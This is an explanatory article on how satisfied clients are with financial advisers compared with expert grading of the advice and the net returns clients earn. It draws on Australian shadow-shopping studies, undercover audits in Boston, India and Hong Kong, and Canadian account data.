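# Client Satisfaction with Financial Advisers and What Their Advice Earns

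## What advisers do, how they are paid, and why clients cannot easily judge them

A financial adviser is paid to help households decide how much to save, where to invest, what insurance to buy and when they can afford to retire. Retail advisers serve ordinary households rather than pension funds or the very rich. The United States had more than 600,000 registered representatives (people licensed to sell securities) in 2022, according to a research review, *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024). *Beyond Performance* (Previtero and Xing, 2025) cites a figure of 56% for the share of American households that use an adviser.

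Clients tend to think well of their advisers and keep them for a long time. Previtero and Xing found that, among more than 500,000 Canadian clients between 1999 and 2012, 8.8% left their adviser in a given year, which implies an average stay of 11.4 years. Their study starts from the fact that advised portfolios tend to earn less than cheap passive ones. Clients may stay because they cannot see what the advice costs them, or because they are knowingly paying for something other than returns. Both could be true, even of the same client. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what an adviser does, who pays for it, and how much a client could find out.

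### What the client buys

According to Reuter and Schoar, an adviser's main tasks are to build a portfolio that fits the client's finances and appetite for risk, explain how investments work, keep the client from selling in a panic when markets fall, revise the plan when circumstances change, and sometimes reduce tax. Previtero and Xing add budgeting, saving for a child's education, insurance and estate planning. Much of this work never shows up in a portfolio's return, but a client may reasonably pay for non-investment services such as planning, tax help and reassurance.

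Reassurance can raise a client's returns. Reuter and Schoar describe a model by the economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny in which a trusted adviser gives nervous clients the peace of mind to hold shares, when they would otherwise keep everything in a money market fund. The client keeps part of the extra return from shares, and the adviser takes the rest as a fee. The adviser does not cheat the client, but the client still earns less than an index fund would have paid.

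*Financial Advice* (Finke, 2013) gives the economist's rule that an adviser is worth hiring when the expected gain over a lifetime exceeds the fees and expenses. The rule is sound but hard to apply, because a household able to estimate that gain would probably need less advice than most.

### How advisers earn their money

Under commission, a fund company or insurer pays the adviser, or the adviser's firm, when the client buys its product. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2010), Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent trained visitors, posing as clients with savings of roughly $50,000 or $100,000, to advisers in the Boston area. Those advisers were usually paid this way. Reuter and Schoar point out that brokers on commission earn only when clients buy or sell. Such a broker earns nothing for telling a client to leave a sound portfolio alone, but gains from trades the client does not need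 and earns more from products that pay higher commissions.

There are arguments for commission. Reuter and Schoar summarise a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which an adviser on a flat wage makes no effort to find new clients. Commission motivates the adviser to look for them, but also creates a temptation to sell indiscriminately. Commission can also spread the cost of advice, so that small savers get some without paying up front. Evidence from Britain, which banned fund commissions to advisers in 2013, is one way to test whether small savers lose out when commission is removed.

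An adviser paid a percentage of assets might charge 1% a year of the money under management. Needless trading no longer raises the adviser's income, but a larger account does, as Reuter and Schoar note. The adviser therefore has a reason to discourage anything that shrinks the account: paying off the mortgage, buying an annuity, leaving an old pension where it is. The fee also rises with the client's wealth, while much of the work does not. Previtero and Xing calculate that 1% of the median account in their Canadian data, C$23,500, is C$235 a year. That equals 6.4 hours' pay for an average Canadian employee but covers few meetings with an adviser, which helps explain why firms on this model prefer richer clients.

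Some clients pay by the hour or a flat fee, so the adviser has no stake in which fund they choose. An hourly rate still gives the adviser some reason to make the plan longer and more complicated than necessary, and a flat annual fee gives some reason to do as little as possible, but these problems seem milder. The larger problem is that people with modest savings rarely buy advice this way. Mullainathan and colleagues report that hourly advice was often unavailable or cost several hundred dollars for a first visit. The same sum is much easier to overlook when it is part of a fund's annual charges. Reuter and Schoar argue that when clients do not realise that advice is never free, even advisers who would like to state a clear price may have to hide it, because those who hide it look cheaper. They see automated advice as a possible way to lower the price, though a firm could build the same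 conflicts into an algorithm that households and regulators cannot easily inspect.

### Suitability and fiduciary duty

Conflicted advice is advice from someone who earns more if the client chooses one product over another. American law has dealt with it through two standards. Suitability requires a broker to have reasonable grounds for believing that a recommendation fits the customer's age, finances, tax position, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance. Fiduciary duty requires advisers to always serve the client's best interest and never put their own interest first.

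*Suitability*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, sets out the suitability rule for brokers. The *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, sets out the fiduciary standard for advisers. If two funds hold nearly the same shares, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1.5%, both might be suitable for the same client, though a fiduciary would have a hard time defending the more expensive one. The standards have since become less distinct, because a newer SEC rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, replaces the suitability rule wherever it applies, and the SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* traces the newer rule to the same fiduciary principles.

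However, advisers with a fiduciary duty can still have conflicts of interest. The SEC allows an adviser to keep a conflict after disclosing it fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. This covers conflicts that sway the adviser consciously or unconsciously. To give informed consent, the client must be able to work out how much the conflict is likely to cost.

### Returns, and four things that are not returns

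The net return is what an investment earns after all fees and commissions. To judge it, a client needs a benchmark, which is a low-cost passive portfolio of similar risk. The benchmark is usually a mix of index funds, which hold a whole market rather than trying to pick winners. Alpha is the return above or below the benchmark after adjusting for risk. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash earns) divided by its volatility, or how much its returns fluctuate.

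A made-up example shows why returns need to be adjusted for risk. Suppose cash pays 2%, the share market returns 7%, and a client's portfolio returns 7.5% after fees. If the portfolio tends to move 1.2 times as far as the market, it should have earned 2 + 1.2 × (7 − 2) = 8%, so its alpha is minus half a percentage point. If its volatility is 20% and the market's is 15%, its Sharpe ratio is 5.5/20, or about 0.28, compared with 5/15, or about 0.33, for the market. The client took more risk than the market and earned less for each unit of it, but can't see this from a statement that shows only the 7.5% return.

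Client satisfaction is what clients say about an adviser or a piece of advice, usually on a rating scale. Trust is a willingness to rely on the adviser without checking. Staying means keeping the adviser for any reason, including the bother of moving an account. Advice quality is how well a recommendation fits the client's situation and how much it costs, judged from what was known when the adviser gave it. The four often occur together, and people often confuse them, but they can differ. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, an article on Australian research, Hazel Bateman describes clients who think their advice very good when an objective evaluation finds it poor. "Because they trust the adviser they keep going back," she says. Good advice could also leave clients dissatisfied, for example if the adviser tells them to spend less and work three years longer.

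### Why advice is a credence good

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their worth. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying for it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. Their standard example was repair work. A motorist can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new engine. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the two conditions that create the problem: the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer does not, and the same seller diagnoses the fault and sells the repair because doing both jobs together is cheaper.

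Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, identify three ways such a sale can go wrong, all of which can occur in financial advice. Overtreatment is selling an expensive service when a cheap one would do, such as an actively managed fund to a client whom an index fund would serve as well. Undertreatment is selling a cheap service when the client needs more, such as an off-the-shelf stock portfolio to someone with a complicated tax position. Overcharging is billing for work that nobody did, such as an annual review.

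Evidence from other trades suggests that sellers take advantage of customers who know less than they do. Chiu and Karni cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, though doctors may differ from their patients in other ways. They also cite a field experiment in Athens, in which taxi drivers took passengers who knew less about the best route on significantly longer detours.

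Financial advice is in one respect harder to judge than car repair, because a motorist at least learns whether the car runs. Someone saving for retirement may wait thirty years to learn whether the money was enough, and by then a rising market may have made up for a poor plan or a crash may have ruined a good one. So the client can't tell whether the advice was necessary, or for a very long time whether it was sufficient. A second opinion would help, but Mullainathan and colleagues found that many advisers were unwilling to recommend specific funds until the client had moved money to their firm. The researchers compare this to a car dealer who wants a down payment before the test drive.

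Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep sellers honest in a credence market under certain conditions, one of which is that customers are all alike. Clients of financial advisers differ, and Reuter and Schoar observe that those who know least stand to gain most from advice but are least able to spot bad advice. If clients cannot tell good advice from bad, careful advisers get no reward for their care. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that well-meaning advisers might even have to stop recommending cheap funds in order to stay in business.

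All this assumes that the expert knows the right answer, which may not always be true. Reuter and Schoar review evidence that some advisers hold mistaken beliefs about investing and buy for themselves much the same expensive funds that they sell to clients. Such an adviser is sincere, so a client looking for signs of dishonesty will not find any.

### What a cost of 1.5 points does, and how long it takes to notice

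A small yearly cost can greatly reduce a client's savings over time. If a client invests $100,000 and leaves it alone for 30 years, it grows to about $574,000 at 6% a year, but to about $375,000 at 4.5%. A cost of 1.5 percentage points a year therefore reduces the final sum by about 35%, because the client loses both the money paid and what it would have earned.

It seems that anyone would notice a loss of that size. A further illustration shows why they might not. Give the client perfect records and the correct benchmark (which is generous, since many clients misjudge their own returns). Her portfolio will not trail the benchmark by exactly 1.5 points each year. It holds different things, so in some years it will be well ahead and in others far behind. Suppose that this yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5%. After T years, the average difference has a standard error of 5/√T, and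 a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck is that the average should be at least two standard errors from zero. Setting 1.5 = 2 × 5/√T gives

T = (2 × 5 / 1.5)² ≈ 44 years.

Even then, about half of the clients bearing this cost would fall short of the threshold. Clients in Previtero and Xing's data stay 11.4 years on average. After that long, the standard error is still about 1.5 points, as large as the cost itself. Assuming the usual bell curve, roughly one in six clients bearing the cost would be ahead of the benchmark and might well recommend their adviser to friends.

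The wait depends heavily on the 5% standard deviation. For a portfolio that follows its benchmark closely, with a standard deviation of 2%, it falls to about seven years. Clear statements help because they let a client read her fee instead of inferring it from her returns. But the 1.5 points may also include poor fund selection, bad timing and commissions built into a product's price, which a statement does not list separately.

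Researchers can get round this problem by pooling data from many clients. If the differences were independent, 44 clients observed for one year would be as informative as one client observed for 44 years. But clients of the same adviser often hold the same funds and do well or badly together, so a study needs many advisers and preferably several years. Even a large sample doesn't show what the clients would have done without an adviser. Reuter and Schoar argue that whether advice harms clients depends on this, because someone whose savings would otherwise have sat in cash may be better off with an expensive adviser than with none.

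The alternative is to judge the recommendation when the adviser makes it. Some of that judgement will be contestable, because theories of the best portfolio keep changing and a grader may not know about a client's health or job security. The standards for fees and diversification are more settled, and both can be checked on the first day. If an adviser recommends a fund that charges 1.5% when a near-identical one charges 0.1%, the advice is poor even if the client's investments do well over the next decade. Her return, whether high or low, is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Judging that quality requires the recommendation itself and the recommendations that a great many other clients received.

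## Studies that graded the advice: shadow shopping and undercover visits

Researchers have used two methods to collect advice for grading. In shadow shopping, real clients seek advice for themselves and experts grade it, so researchers can compare the client's opinion of the advice with an expert's. In an undercover audit, trained visitors pose as clients with assigned portfolios and record the advice. There is no real client to ask, but the researchers decide what each visitor brings to the meeting, which makes it easier to work out why advisers recommend what they do.

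### Retirement advice in Australia

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), has used shadow shopping several times. The fieldwork for its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012) took place in 2011. The study examined advice to 64 people, who sought it on their own initiative and found their own advisers, according to ASIC's summary of the findings (2012). The advisers worked for 36 licensed firms. The clients were aged 50 to 68, according to an InvestSMART news report. They paid for the advice themselves and received only a token incentive from the agency that recruited them, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012). The advisers did not know about the study, so they had no reason to take special care.

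Such studies are small because they are expensive. Based on figures the regulator gave the Senate, the agency cost A$169,400, or about A$2,650 per client, and the work also took four full-time staff ten months.

The regulator's analysts graded each piece of advice as good, adequate or poor, using benchmarks they had developed with a 12-person group that included people from the industry, the financial ombudsman service and a consumer panel. They looked first at how well the adviser had investigated the client's circumstances, then at the strategy, then at the products. Advice was poor if the adviser lacked the reasonable basis that Australian law requires. Adequate advice had merits but also significant weaknesses in its strategy or products.

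The analysts graded 39% of the advice poor, 58% adequate and 3% good. Of the clients, 86% called their advice good quality and 5% called it poor, as InvestSMART reports, and about 81% said they trusted it "a lot". Converted into numbers of clients, the two sets of ratings look like this:

| | Good | In between | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' ratings | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Analysts' grades | 2 | 37 | 25 |

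The contrast between 86% and 3%, which press reports emphasized, exaggerates the gap between clients and analysts. The analysts' "good" was a demanding grade, and a client who called her advice good may have meant only that it was sound, as many of the adequate cases more or less were. The poor ratings are more informative. The analysts thought that 25 clients had received poor advice, but only three clients thought their own advice was poor.

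The totals also limit how well the clients could have told good advice from bad. Only nine of the 64 did not call their advice good. Even if all nine were among the 25 with poor advice, the other 16 called poor advice good. By the same reasoning, at least 13 of the 25 trusted the advice "a lot". ASIC reports that participants rated their advisers and the advice highly even when the advice was poor. Ratings may still have been somewhat lower where the advice was worse, but a high rating was not a reliable sign of acceptable advice.

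Professional Planner's *Consumers can’t tell good advice from bad* (2012), a trade report on a meeting of planners in Brisbane, mentions a continuing argument about whether 64 cases are enough. If the 64 were a random draw from all retirement advice in Australia, the true share of poor advice could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 51%. The clients were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is wider, and 39% is not a precise estimate for the whole industry. The finding that many clients approve of poor advice depends much less on the sample size, because it compares two verdicts on the same 64 cases.

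### What was wrong with the poor advice

Only a minority of the faults the analysts found concerned paperwork. Professional Planner reports that advisers did a poor job of finding out about the client's circumstances in 16 cases, 15 of which received a poor grade overall. All 25 cases graded poor overall had a poor strategy. Some advisers left out crucial topics such as the client's debts. About 44% of the advice documents did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement, according to ASIC, and about a third contained no projection of income and spending, though sometimes for a valid reason.

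InvestSMART's *Financial advisers don't make the grade*, a column by the financial consultant Bruce Brammall, adds that only six of the 64 advisers earned a good grade for strategy, and four of those six let the client down in other ways, such as poor product recommendations. Four advisers told clients to set up a self-managed pension fund, whose running costs make little sense for a small balance. The regulator thought three of the four had not justified the recommendation.

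Two cases show how a client can be happy with advice that works against her. In the first, from Brammall's column, a client had enough money to retire on, had modest needs and wanted to take less risk. The adviser put most of the client's retirement money into shares and property. The advice document stated the mix of investments but did not explain it properly, and the client believed the adviser had reduced the risk.

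InvestorDaily's *When the wicked carried us away in captivity* (2012) describes a second case, in which an advice document explained how lower fees lead to a larger retirement balance but recommended switching to a product with fewer features and annual fees ten times as high. The document also showed that the switch would leave the clients tens of thousands of dollars worse off. In what seems to be the same case, Money Management reports that the investor rated the advice highly and followed it, even though the adviser had disclosed all of this.

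The hour-long interviews with participants help to explain this. Professional Planner reports evidence from the interviews that clients had not properly read the documents their advisers prepared. The clients judged the advice by whether the adviser seemed trustworthy and asked what appeared to be the right questions. These are sensible things to look for, but a client cannot easily tell whether a question is the right one or whether the adviser used the answer.

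Nearly all the cases in the sample involved a conflict of interest, and in 78% the adviser earned commission or a fee based on a percentage of the client's assets. Advisers recommended new or replacement products in 57 cases, and almost three-quarters of those recommendations were for in-house products, which are sold by the adviser's firm or its parent company. Brammall reports that 11 of 14 advisers from the four biggest banks recommended an in-house product, while InvestorDaily reports 11 of 13. Money Management quotes the regulator as saying that some of these products were at least as good as what the client already had, while others cost more or were recommended without an adequate reason for switching.

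However, this study is a poor test of whether conflicts make advice worse. If 78% of the advisers had conflicted pay, only about 14 did not, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The regulator's earlier study provides more evidence on this question.

### Superannuation advice in 2005

Superannuation is Australia's compulsory retirement saving system. In 2005 a reform known as Super Choice gave many workers the right to choose their own fund, and the regulator, ASIC, wanted to know whether advisers were obeying the law when they told people where to put their money. The research company Roy Morgan phoned 19,000 households at random to find people who had recently received professional advice on superannuation or intended to get it (Fielding, *Conducting the shadow shop*, 2006). The survey collected 306 examples of advice from 259 advisers at 102 licensed firms (ASIC, *Survey finds quality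 of advice on super still needs improvement*, 2006). ASIC staff, some with planning qualifications, then assessed whether each piece of advice complied with the law.

The assessors judged 16% of the advice unreasonable given the client's needs, and a further 3% probably unreasonable. A third of the advice to switch funds lacked credible reasons and risked leaving the client worse off. Some advisers had not looked into the client's existing fund before recommending a new one, or had overlooked insurance that the client would lose by leaving. The assessors found that advice on broader matters, such as how much to contribute and how to save tax, was generally helpful.

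The 2011 study assessed advice on planning a whole retirement, which is harder than choosing a fund, the task in the 2005 study. It also used new benchmarks and a much smaller sample, so the rise from 19% in 2005 to 39% in 2011 does not mean that Australian advice had become twice as bad.

*ASIC denies enforcement failure* (Fielding, 2006) reports that unreasonable advice was six times more common when advisers had a conflict of interest over their pay, and three times more common when they had ties to the company that made the product. The regulator, ASIC, described these results cautiously. In a later submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *PJC Inquiry into Financial Products and Services in Australia* (2009), it wrote only that the survey "suggested" a link between conflicts of interest and unreasonable advice.

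That caution is justified because clients were not randomly assigned to conflicted and unconflicted advisers, so the two groups of clients may have differed. The regulator counted a conflict where the adviser would earn more if the client followed the recommendation, or where the product came from a company connected to the adviser's firm. An adviser who tells a client to stay where she is will usually have no such conflict, and that advice is also less likely to be unreasonable. Some of the three-to-six-fold difference may therefore reflect whether the advice was to switch or to stay. The advisers' pay may still be why they recommended switching, but the ratio does not measure how much advice would improve if the conflict disappeared.

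The earlier study has a satisfaction figure for clients whose advice failed, which the published totals of the later one lack. InvestorDaily's *Financial planners set for advice blow* (2012) quotes a submission in which the regulator said that 85% of clients whose advice clearly lacked a reasonable basis were satisfied with it. If that percentage applies to all of the roughly 49 clients in that position, a firm that investigated every client who was not satisfied would have found about seven of the bad cases and missed about 42.

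The head of the Investment and Financial Services Association, a trade body, welcomed the finding that only 5% of consumers were dissatisfied and called it a dramatic improvement on a 2003 survey (Kelly, 2006, *Industry stakeholders welcome ASIC’s verdict*). Advice may have improved, but the fall in dissatisfaction is weak evidence of that if most clients who received unreasonable advice were satisfied.

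### Were the experts and the clients rating different things?

Some advisers rejected the comparison. "It's not what ASIC thinks; it's what the clients think," said one quoted in Brammall's InvestSMART column on the retirement study. Brammall found this reply scary because it implies that an adviser only needs to be liked. A better version of the objection is that the analysts graded a recommendation against benchmarks, while the client rated an experience that may have included relief at having a plan, a patient explanation of the pension rules, and the sense that somebody competent was in charge. A client who values these things and gets them is not mistaken when she says she is satisfied.

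This is partly right. Nobody can grade reassurance from a file, and an adviser may have explained in conversation what the document left unclear. The clients in the interviews did talk more about the adviser than about the plan.

The analysts graded more than investment products, which weakens the argument that they overlooked the other services clients value. They also assessed whether the adviser had understood the client's circumstances, chosen a strategy that met the client's goals and communicated it clearly. Much of that is planning, which is what clients are supposedly buying if they are not buying returns. Ignoring a client's debts, for example, is a failure of planning.

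Second, some clients were wrong about matters of fact. The client who wanted less risk ended up in shares and property. That advice failed by the client's own standard, not only the analysts', and the client did not know it. The clients who lost tens of thousands of dollars are a less clear case. They may have read that figure and decided the relationship was worth the money, but given what the interviews revealed about clients' reading, it seems more likely that they never took it in.

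Third, even if the objection is entirely correct and clients were rating the service while the experts were rating the recommendation, a high client rating is no evidence about the recommendation. The clients would not have been foolish, but a firm still couldn't use their ratings to check the quality of its advice. Professional Planner reported the same conclusion from the Brisbane meeting, that a firm that assesses its advice by questioning its own clients may get a misleading picture.

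The graders also may not have been neutral. Peter Kell presented the 2012 results as a commissioner of the regulator. Money Management's *Industry upbeat in wake of findings* reports that in 2006 he led the Australian Consumers' Association, which called for wider powers over conflicts of interest. The retirement study came out just after parliament had voted for new rules on advisers' pay and duties, which the regulator supported. But industry representatives had helped develop the benchmarks. At the Brisbane meeting, Deen Sanders of the Financial Planning Association said that the problems resembled those his association found in its own enforcement work, and an official of the ombudsman service said the results were fairly consistent with what she saw. Their remarks suggest that the faults were real, but they cannot confirm the 39%, because both officials see more bad advice than a typical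 client would.

The grades also leave open how much money the poor advice cost, because the analysts judged the recommendations and not the clients' later returns.

### The audit of advisers in Boston

Shadow shopping uses real clients, so when an adviser recommends an expensive fund, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a conflict of interest, the client or the adviser's honest opinion. Mullainathan and colleagues addressed this in their audit of Boston advisers, most of whom worked on commission, by controlling the client's side of the conversation.

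A company that specialises in audits found and trained the visitors, under the researchers' supervision. Candidates studied an online course on financial products, attended a training session by video and took a test, which about one in ten failed. Neither the company nor the visitors knew why the researchers had chosen those portfolios. Each visitor played only one part, to avoid confusion, and the researchers assigned the parts at random.

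There were four of them:

- A returns chaser, who held 30% of the portfolio in a fund for a single industry that had done well in the previous year, and who asked which other industries had been doing well.
- An employee who held 30% of the portfolio in the shares of the company he or she worked for and spoke well of it.
- An investor with a diversified, cheap portfolio of index funds and bonds.
- A saver with everything in certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank deposits), who was willing to take more risk for a higher return.

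The design varies how closely the adviser's interest matches the client's. The returns chaser needs to hear that last year's winners are a poor guide to next year's, but a client who keeps changing funds generates fees. The employee needs to sell the company's shares, because if the company fails he loses his job and his savings together. Good advice also benefits the adviser in this case, since the money from the sale has to be reinvested. The index investor needs hardly any advice, and an honest adviser would earn almost nothing from saying so. The saver in deposits could benefit from shares, which an adviser would be happy to sell.

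Each visitor phoned an adviser, made an appointment and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside any employer's plan. The meeting usually lasted about an hour. Visitors showed the adviser their assigned holdings on paper and took notes, as clients normally do. Apart from the assigned part of their story, they mostly told the truth about themselves, including their marital status and number of children. They then had 24 hours to complete a multiple-choice survey about the visit. The researchers also collected any written recommendations, and the audit company used advisers' business cards to check that the visits had happened.

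The advisers did some things well. In more than 75% of visits they asked about matters such as income, occupation, other savings and family, all of which should affect a portfolio. On average they recommended putting about two-thirds of the money into shares, broadly in line with standard theory for long-term savers. They advised people with higher incomes to hold more in shares. A client who judged the meeting by whether the adviser asked sensible questions, as the Australian clients did, would probably have been satisfied.

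The recommendations were less impressive. In nearly half of the visits, the adviser suggested an actively managed fund, whose managers charge more to try to beat the market. Advisers encouraged investing in an index fund in just 21 visits, or 7.5%. They did mention fees, but usually played them down. The researchers cite as typical the remark that a fund's 2% fee was "not very much above industry average". That fee is $2,000 a year on a $100,000 account.

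The most revealing result is how advisers responded to the index investor, who already held the kind of low-cost portfolio that textbooks recommend. They were unsupportive and suggested moving into actively managed funds. That advice is hard to defend as a service to the client, even if some of the advisers sincerely believed in active management. Advisers were broadly supportive of the returns chaser's strategy, even though it was bad for the client and increased fees.

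Advisers neither encouraged nor actively discouraged the employee's holding of company shares, although commission alone would have given them a reason to push for a sale. They were also much less likely to suggest active funds to this visitor than to the others. The researchers call this catering, which means giving clients the recommendation they already favour. Criticising someone's employer in a first meeting might damage the adviser's credibility. Another explanation the researchers offer is that advisers took such clients to be more passive investors. If catering is the right explanation, the advisers gave up an immediate fee to be agreeable, presumably because an offended client does not come back.

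The researchers assigned the portfolios at random, so differences in how advisers treated the four kinds of visitor are unlikely to come from differences in the visitors themselves. This is an advantage over the Australian studies. The overall percentages are less meaningful because they are averages over a mix of clients that the researchers chose. Few people, for example, go to a Boston adviser to ask what to do with an efficient portfolio of index funds.

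The other weakness is that the visitors had no money to hand over. Many advisers gave specific recommendations only to people who had already moved their accounts, so the researchers mostly analysed the type of advice and the reasons for it. A real client who moved her money might have received better advice at the second meeting. The visitors were also not typical clients because they had all just passed a course in the basics of investing.

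### Life insurance agents in India

Experts disagree about portfolios, so critics can dispute a portfolio's grade. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) studied advice that leaves less room for dispute. They sent trained visitors to life insurance agents in India, who sell both term and whole life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the buyer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, costs far more and pays the agent more commission.

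The researchers calculated that an Indian customer could do better than the whole life policy by buying term insurance for the same cover and putting the rest of the money in a bank. Economists call the whole life policy dominated, because the alternative gave at least as much in every situation and more in some. The agents overwhelmingly recommended the dominated products, and a grader can judge that advice bad without knowing the customer's tolerance for risk or having a theory of the best portfolio.

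Agents also tended to go along with visitors who expressed a mistaken belief about which kind of policy suited them. A customer who hears an expert confirm what she already thought has reason to feel that she got good advice. The study covers only insurance agents, and most buyers probably know that an agent is there to sell something, so the results may not carry over to advisers who claim to be impartial. But they do show that agents will recommend a plainly worse product to people who can't tell the difference.

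### Women and men in Hong Kong

Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, used undercover visits to find out whether advisers treat women differently. In 2018 and 2019 they sent men and women to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong that serve ordinary investors, not including banks. Each visitor said they wanted to invest for retirement and asked for specific products. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor a character with high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and an interest in local or international investments.

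The researchers called advice suboptimal if it exposed the client to risk that the market does not reward. They could not grade it by its fees, as one might in the United States, because Hong Kong had only three funds that tracked the broad market index. An investor in a few individual shares bears unrewarded risk because those particular companies may do badly, and on average she earns nothing extra for a risk she could have avoided by spreading her money. Even someone who loves risk can get it more efficiently from a diversified portfolio. By this test, 38% of visits ended with recommendations for individual risky securities only, and 39% with recommendations for local securities only.

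The two kinds of firm that took part earn money differently. Securities firms trade on the stock exchange themselves and keep the whole commission on a client's trades. Financial planning firms have to pass trades to a broker and keep only part of the commission, but they earn commission from a wider range of products. Securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, compared with 25% at the planning firms. This fits with advisers recommending what pays them, although the researchers did not assign firms their business models, and the two kinds of firm attract different clients.

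The planning firms gave better advice on average, but women were more likely than men to receive undiversified or purely local recommendations from them, especially if the women seemed confident, tolerant of risk or interested in local investments. There was no such difference at the securities firms.

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of an adviser's incentives. Recommending several individual securities earns the adviser more commission than recommending one diversified fund. But a client who dislikes the advice will not return, so the adviser has a reason to recommend whatever the client seems to want, such as risky shares for clients willing to take risks or local shares for those with local interests. The adviser also risks losing knowledgeable clients, who will recognise the advice as bad and leave. If advisers believe that women know less about finance than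 men, they will think it safer to give women this kind of advice. At planning firms, which attract less knowledgeable clients, the assumed difference between women and men is larger, and so is the difference in advice.

The model explains why only the planning firms treated women worse, which simple dislike of confident women would not. This explanation is an inference, because nobody observed what the advisers believed. In the model, an adviser gains from bad advice only as long as the client doesn't recognise it, so client satisfaction helps bad advice persist.

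The researchers also cite earlier work on satisfaction, which found that advisers spend less time with women and offer them fewer products, yet women report being more satisfied with their advisers than men do. They give this as a reason not to rely on clients' own reports of advice quality, though women may have had different expectations or valued other parts of the service more.

The visits in Hong Kong, like those in Boston, captured only the first meeting. Advisers might correct themselves later, though it seems unlikely that they would plan to do so mainly for women. To check whether their results depended on how they defined bad advice, the researchers also looked at how the recommended securities later performed relative to the market, and they found a similar pattern. But nobody followed these recommendations. A real client's net return would also have depended on how much of the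 advice she followed and when she sold.

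## Account records: what advised clients earn after fees

Account records show what real clients earned, which the studies that graded advice did not measure. They also list the funds these clients bought and the fees they paid, and some cover hundreds of thousands of people over more than a decade. The records do not show how satisfied the clients were or what they would have earned without an adviser.

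### How much depends on the adviser

Much of the best evidence comes from Canada. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) used records from four large financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients, to test whether advisers fit portfolios to their clients, a large part of what clients pay for. They looked mainly at the percentage of each portfolio in shares, which largely determines its risk.

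Advisers adjusted portfolios somewhat for clients' risk tolerance and age. The clients least willing to take risks held 40% of their money in shares on average, and the most willing held 80%. The percentage in shares peaked at about 75% before age 40 and fell by 5 to 10 points as retirement approached. A life-cycle fund, which moves money from shares to bonds as retirement gets closer, would have made a much bigger change. Older clients held substantially more in shares than they would have in such a fund, and younger clients held less.

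However, risk tolerance, age, income, occupation, financial knowledge and the clients' other recorded traits together explained only 12% of the variation in how much they held in shares. To find out how much of the rest came from the adviser, the researchers estimated adviser fixed effects. An adviser's fixed effect is a single number that measures how far the portfolios of that adviser's clients tend to lie above or below what the clients' own traits would predict. The equation is

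percentage in shares = μ + θX + ε,

where μ is the adviser's fixed effect, X is the client's traits, θ is the weight that each trait carries, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

Suppose two clients are both 55, with the same income and risk tolerance, and that these traits predict 60% in shares. If one client's adviser has a fixed effect of +10 points and the other's has −10, the first client will hold about 70% in shares and the second about 50%, with nothing in either client's file to account for the difference. A gap of this size is realistic, since in the Canadian data, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changes the percentage in shares by 20 points.

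Adding the adviser effects raised the explained variation from 12% to 30%, after adjusting for the improvement in fit that would come by chance from adding thousands of extra terms to an equation. The adviser mattered even more for the split of clients' risky money between Canadian and foreign shares. Client traits explained 4% of that variation, and advisers another 24%.

Advisers may not be the cause of these differences, because cautious people might look for cautious advisers. Clients of the same adviser would then have similar portfolios whatever the adviser said. To test this, Foerster and colleagues followed clients whose adviser died, retired or resigned. After the change, these clients' portfolios moved away from the mix common among the old adviser's clients and towards the mix common among the new adviser's. Few of them seem to have chosen the new adviser for a particular style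 of investing. In a draft of a companion study, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) report that 85% of such clients stayed with the same firm, and that 87% of those who stayed ended up with the same new adviser, because firms usually hand over a whole list of clients at once.

The choice of adviser explains more of the variation in clients' portfolios than everything on the client's form, including the questions about risk that are supposed to make the advice personal. Clients can't easily notice this because each sees only the portfolio her own adviser recommended. Still, advisers don't simply give all their clients the same portfolio, as about 70% of the variation is unexplained by either the adviser or the client's traits.

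Foerster and colleagues estimate that an advised portfolio costs 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than a life-cycle fund. On the median Canadian account of C$23,500, that is about C$590 a year, about C$350 of it extra. The earlier 30-year example used the same 1.5-point difference.

### What a net return of −3% means

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) studied two of the same institutions, with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. They report that clients had a net alpha of −3% a year, meaning that after fees they earned 3 percentage points less than a benchmark of similar risk. In a year when the benchmark earned 8%, a typical client would have earned about 5%.

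The 2018 draft breaks this figure down. Before fees, the clients' alpha was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so their funds did about as well as the market for the risk they took. Fund charges averaged 2.36% a year. After these charges, alpha was −3.07% in the most detailed of the three models, which adjusts for bonds, small companies and other known sources of return. Sales charges and other fees, minus any refunds, reduced alpha to −3.22%.

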